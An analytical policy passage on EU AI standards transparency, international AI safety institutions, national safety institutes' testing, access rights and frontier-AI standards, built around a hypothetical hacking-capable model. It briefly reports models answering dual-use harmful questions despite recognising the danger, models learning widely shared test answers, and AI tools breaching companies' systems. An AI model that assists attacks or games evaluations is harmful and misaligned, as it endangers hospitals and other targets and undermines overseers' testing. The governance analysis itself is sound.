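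The Commission replied in February 2026 that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the Court's rulings do not cover drafts and minutes. It said publishing these would also harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It rejected the conflict-of-interest rules it applies to its own expert groups, arguing that they would exclude companies that make AI systems and whose technical knowledge the committee needs. It also noted that other groups already take part. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness, which reviews a public newsletter, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The EU helps pay for such work, but the funding is modest. ETUC receives an average of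 about €366,000 a year for standardisation in all fields, not only AI.

The two sides disagree even about who sits on the committee. Galvagna wrote in 2023 that most of the experts were company employees. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. The membership may have changed in two years, or some of the independents may be consultants with clients in industry. Outsiders cannot tell, because the results are on a password-protected platform and the membership list does not give professional affiliations. The complaint was right on this point, regardless of what the law requires.

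In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to minutes and lists of participants. In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration, according to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), because the Commission holds the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of their work and is trying to involve more of civil society. She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness, but it is free to ignore them because the Ombudsman cannot compel an EU institution to act.

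Wider participation could slow down work that is already late, because consensus is harder to reach among more people, particularly when some want to discuss rights and others test methods. CEN and CENELEC seemed to accept part of this reasoning in October 2025, when they gave the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts. But there is little evidence that civil society caused the delay. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission expressed concern about the late standards but did not blame civil society for them. It also reported that long procedures make participation expensive for groups representing consumers, workers and small firms, so slow drafting itself keeps people out.

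Leaving them out can cause delays later. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard after the Commission has cited it, and the Commission may then have to restrict or withdraw the citation. A company that relied on that standard to comply would lose some or all of its presumption of conformity. Corporate Europe Observatory mostly asked for affiliations and minutes to be published, which would not add anyone to the meetings.

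## What an international AI safety institution could do

An AI company can train and release a new model faster than a standards committee can agree on a draft, so somebody else has to find out whether the model is dangerous. In August 2024, Leone De Castris and Thomas asked what an international institution could contribute. The OECD, the G7, the G20, UNESCO and the Council of Europe had already produced frameworks for responsible AI. The two researchers considered these a first step, but saw a need for an established international process to identify and assess harmful capabilities, meaning model abilities that could cause serious damage.

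They compared international bodies that handle safety in neighbouring policy areas with the new British and American AI safety institutes, which are state-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. The chapter's abstract groups the functions they identified into three domains, but does not list them one by one or name the international bodies:

- technical research and cooperation
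- safeguards and evaluations
- policymaking and governance support

They also recommend looking at international bodies "from a modular perspective", as sets of functions that states can consider separately. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, both inspects nuclear sites and promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy. States that want inspections of AI companies could copy only the inspection function. Instead of founding a new agency, they could give the task to an existing organisation or share it among their national institutes. Microsoft's *Global Governance*, a collection of case studies on international institutions, likewise focuses more on which functions AI governance needs than on which institution it should imitate.

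On this view, governments can decide who should test models without first settling whether AI is more like nuclear power or air travel. They still have to decide who performs each function and whether the functions work when separated.

### A model that can carry out cyberattacks

Suppose a company has trained a model that can find unknown flaws in common software and use them to break into a hospital's network with little human help. The tasks below illustrate the three domains but are not from the chapter.

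Technical research and cooperation come before any test. Researchers build a copy of a hospital network, decide how much help the model may have, and record how far it gets. If British testers allow ten attempts and Japanese testers allow one, nobody can compare their results. Shared software makes results easier to compare, and several other national institutes already use Inspect, the UK institute's open-source testing framework, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

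Under safeguards and evaluations, the testers get the model before its release. They need to know whether it can carry out the attack and whether its safeguards stop a user who asks it to. A model can recognise danger and still help, as a recent chemistry test showed. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test, which Scale AI developed with the US institute. Scale tested about 30 models on 600 questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. When the models recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose, they still answered in most cases. Testers of the hacking model would therefore have to try to get actual help with an attack. They would also have to keep their test secret, because models can learn the answers to tests that are widely distributed.

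Policymaking and governance support begin when the results arrive. Governments have to decide whether to object to the release, whom to warn and how to help countries that have no institute of their own. They have to decide quickly, because even if the company keeps its model behind good safeguards, attackers may soon be able to download a similar one, and nobody can recall the copies. The UK body, now called the AI Security Institute, found that two recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Software makers would have to use that time to repair the flaws.

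The example resembles recent events. On 3 August, Rozen reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. In late November, British prime minister Andy Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

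Different bodies could perform the three sets of tasks, but each would need information from the others. Governments need test results before they can act on them, and testers need reports of real attacks to keep their tests realistic.

### Four models and seven models

A year before Leone de Castris and Thomas, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, had also started from functions. They identified eight. Four concern science and technology: conducting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries to implement them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as computing power. Ho and colleagues then combined the functions that seemed to support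 each other into four possible institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would establish a scientific position on opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its precedents include the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization.
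- A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to advanced AI, much as the public-private partnership Gavi does with vaccines.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and models they need for work on safety, on the pattern of the physics laboratory CERN.

The hacking model would cause the most trouble for the Collaborative, because wide access would help defenders as well as attackers. A hospital, for example, could use the model to find and repair flaws in its own systems. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that the functions could be grouped differently or given to existing organisations, so their proposal is closer to the modular view than its four named institutions suggest.

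*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 49 proposals for new bodies and sorts them into seven models. They correspond only roughly to the other two schemes:

| Domain in the 2024 chapter | Nearest of the four models | Nearest of the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research and cooperation | AI Safety Project; Commission on Frontier AI | International joint research; scientific consensus-building |
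| Safeguards and evaluations | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if it monitors compliance | Enforcement of standards or restrictions |
| Policymaking and governance support | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Political consensus-building and norm-setting; coordination of policy and regulation |
| No clear counterpart | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits or access; stabilisation and emergency response |

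The match is weakest in the evaluations row, because an institute can test a model without having any power to act on the result. Emergency response also deserves separate treatment. If the hacking model has already shut down hospitals in three countries, someone has to coordinate the repairs that night, which a research network or policy forum is poorly suited to do.

The review also describes five broad approaches to international AI governance. States can regulate AI at home and rely on the effects abroad, apply existing international law, adapt existing organisations, model a new institution on an older one, or create a new kind of institution. The review concentrates on the last two, the only ones that require a new body, because new institutions might cope better with an unfamiliar technology. But it warns that states increasingly prefer to extend what they already have, and events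 since then mostly fit that warning.

### Who performs these functions in late 2026

National institutes do the testing. The UK's AI Safety Institute, part of the science and technology ministry (DSIT), became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 survey, put its budget at £100 million until 2030, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The American institute, also originally called the AI Safety Institute, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

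In August the Trump administration finalised voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack. Rozen reported that officials did not immediately say which measures they would use or how they would report results. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Other governments may learn the results privately, but outside researchers cannot check whether the American and British tests measure the same thing.

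An international network of institutes is supposed to make such comparisons easier. The US commerce secretary launched it in May 2024, and its ten initial members (nine countries and the EU) planned their first meeting for that November in San Francisco, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). China was not among them. The members' mission statement, published in ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, commits them to closer technical alignment on research, testing and guidance. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Institutes also cooperate in pairs. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to share information on risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

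Two international efforts assess the science. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, began with an interim edition in May 2024. The British AI Safety Institute provided the secretariat for that edition. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN took part. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel of 40 experts to produce annual assessments that inform policy without prescribing it.

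Critics had doubted that such bodies could work. The researcher Huw Roberts, whom *International AI Institutions* cites, pointed out that almost two decades of multilateral assessments preceded the IPCC. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) said that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in geopolitical rivalry. States founded the bodies anyway, but it is still unclear whether their reports can lead governments to agree.

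Political agreement is at an earlier stage. The United States announced a dialogue with China in September 2026, including a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Burnham wants the G20 to reach a deal in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. He proposes the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says he needs the support of both the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which is an advantage over the network of institutes. But the G20 has no laboratory, so it would have to rely on national institutes to check whether a model complies with such a principle.

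Most of the tasks in the hacking example therefore already have someone working on them, but the response to an actual attack is less well covered. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found particularly clear gaps in emergency response and in cross-border exercises and sharing of information about risks.

### Access and enforcement

Dividing research, testing and advising governments among three separate bodies could leave none of them with the power to stop a release or make a company hand over its model.

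The UK institute's recent experience supports this objection. The institute has no legal power to demand a model and depends on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain. In September 2026, according to a Politico report they cite, the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The British regained access after 17 days. Even this short an interruption matters if attackers can download a comparable model within four to seven months.

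A new international organisation would not necessarily have done better. It would have only the powers that states gave it, and the United States would have to agree before foreign inspectors could demand access to an American company's model. Ho and colleagues list access to models as a main difficulty for their AI Safety Project, even though the project would be a separate institution. The British testers lacked a legal right to access, which a government can give to a national institute as well as to an international one.

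The EU has created such a right through ordinary legislation. Under Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can require the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a provider that refuses. This works because companies want European customers, so the Commission has less power over a model that its developer does not offer in Europe.

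*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which any company developing a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo audits of the model and of the company's information security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. In principle, this answers the objection, because the work would be divided among many bodies and some of them could still enforce the rules.

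States would have to keep lowering the treaty's threshold, though. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a threshold that just covered the hacking model in 2026 would have to be cut to a tenth by 2028 to cover an equally capable one. And governments that have so far preferred voluntary tests would first have to accept the treaty.

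Inspectors with full powers would also have to know when a model is safe enough. The UK institute told Burnham in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times. It also wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. Burnham read that passage aloud in the exchange published in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

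The objection therefore applies more strongly to today's arrangements than to the modular view. States can reasonably assign research and policy advice to different bodies, but the body that tests models needs a right of access that does not depend on goodwill, and someone must have the power to act on the results. A plan that covered every other function but left out these two would not have stopped the release of the hacking model.

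### Standards for frontier AI

The institutes' methods would be more useful if companies and other testers also adopted them, and standards are one way to achieve this. Several researchers have proposed ways for the institutes to contribute to standards. Kristina Fort, in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argues that they are well placed to contribute because they combine technical expertise with government backing and already work internationally. Fort compares three groups in which they could cooperate, rating each on how quickly it could respond to new developments, how widely others would accept its standards, and how much expertise it has.

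| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

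The Seoul group would give the institutes the most influence because they would write standards themselves and could later submit them to SC 42. Most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff to do this. In SC 42, they could only advise the standards body representing their country or have it nominate one of their experts. SC 42 typically revises a standard every five years but can start earlier. Fort sees the three groups as parallel tracks.

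The ratings are Fort's judgments, based on the politics of 2024. The Seoul group was supposed to act quickly because its members were like-minded, but the White House's request in September 2026 shows that even close allies can cut each other off. The United States and China have announced a channel for AI incidents, which is close to the subject Fort thought most suitable for them. The gap between the first two groups now looks smaller, though neither event proves the ratings wrong.

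Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, are more sceptical about the traditional standards bodies. They interviewed 50 experts who write or use standards about fairness standards for large language models. The interviewees respected the bodies' procedures and broad membership, but reported that few organisations adopt international AI standards, that participation is a problem, and that the bodies struggle with fast technical change and questions of value. ISO/IEC 42001 is one of the exceptions, as organisations have begun to use it.

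Roberts and Ziosi conclude that these bodies should write standards for well-established, "trailing-edge" problems and partner with more agile institutions on "leading-edge" ones. The partners would write detailed technical specifications, which rank below a standard and explain how to apply it. They warn that without a clear division of labour, states and companies could choose whichever institution suits them best. Their evidence comes from fairness, and they do not claim it holds for every area of advanced AI. Hacking ability may be easier to measure than fairness, since a model either gets into the test network or does not, but it changes at least as fast.

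If their advice were applied to the hacking model, SC 42 would write a standard requiring tests before release, independent testers and a record of the results. A safety institute would maintain the test itself and replace it once it became easy for new models. This is compatible with most of what Fort proposes. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) suggest that the institutes also work towards consensus on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will manage dangerous capabilities.

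It is harder to decide who should set thresholds. Fort would let the institutes of like-minded countries agree on how much hacking ability is too much for a model. The institutes have the expertise to measure that ability, but a limit also depends on how much risk the public should bear in exchange for the model's benefits. Technical staff have no special authority on that question, just as a standards committee has none on how much discrimination a hiring tool may cause. The institutes could supply the measurements and leave the limit to elected governments, which would then need to agree on one with each other.
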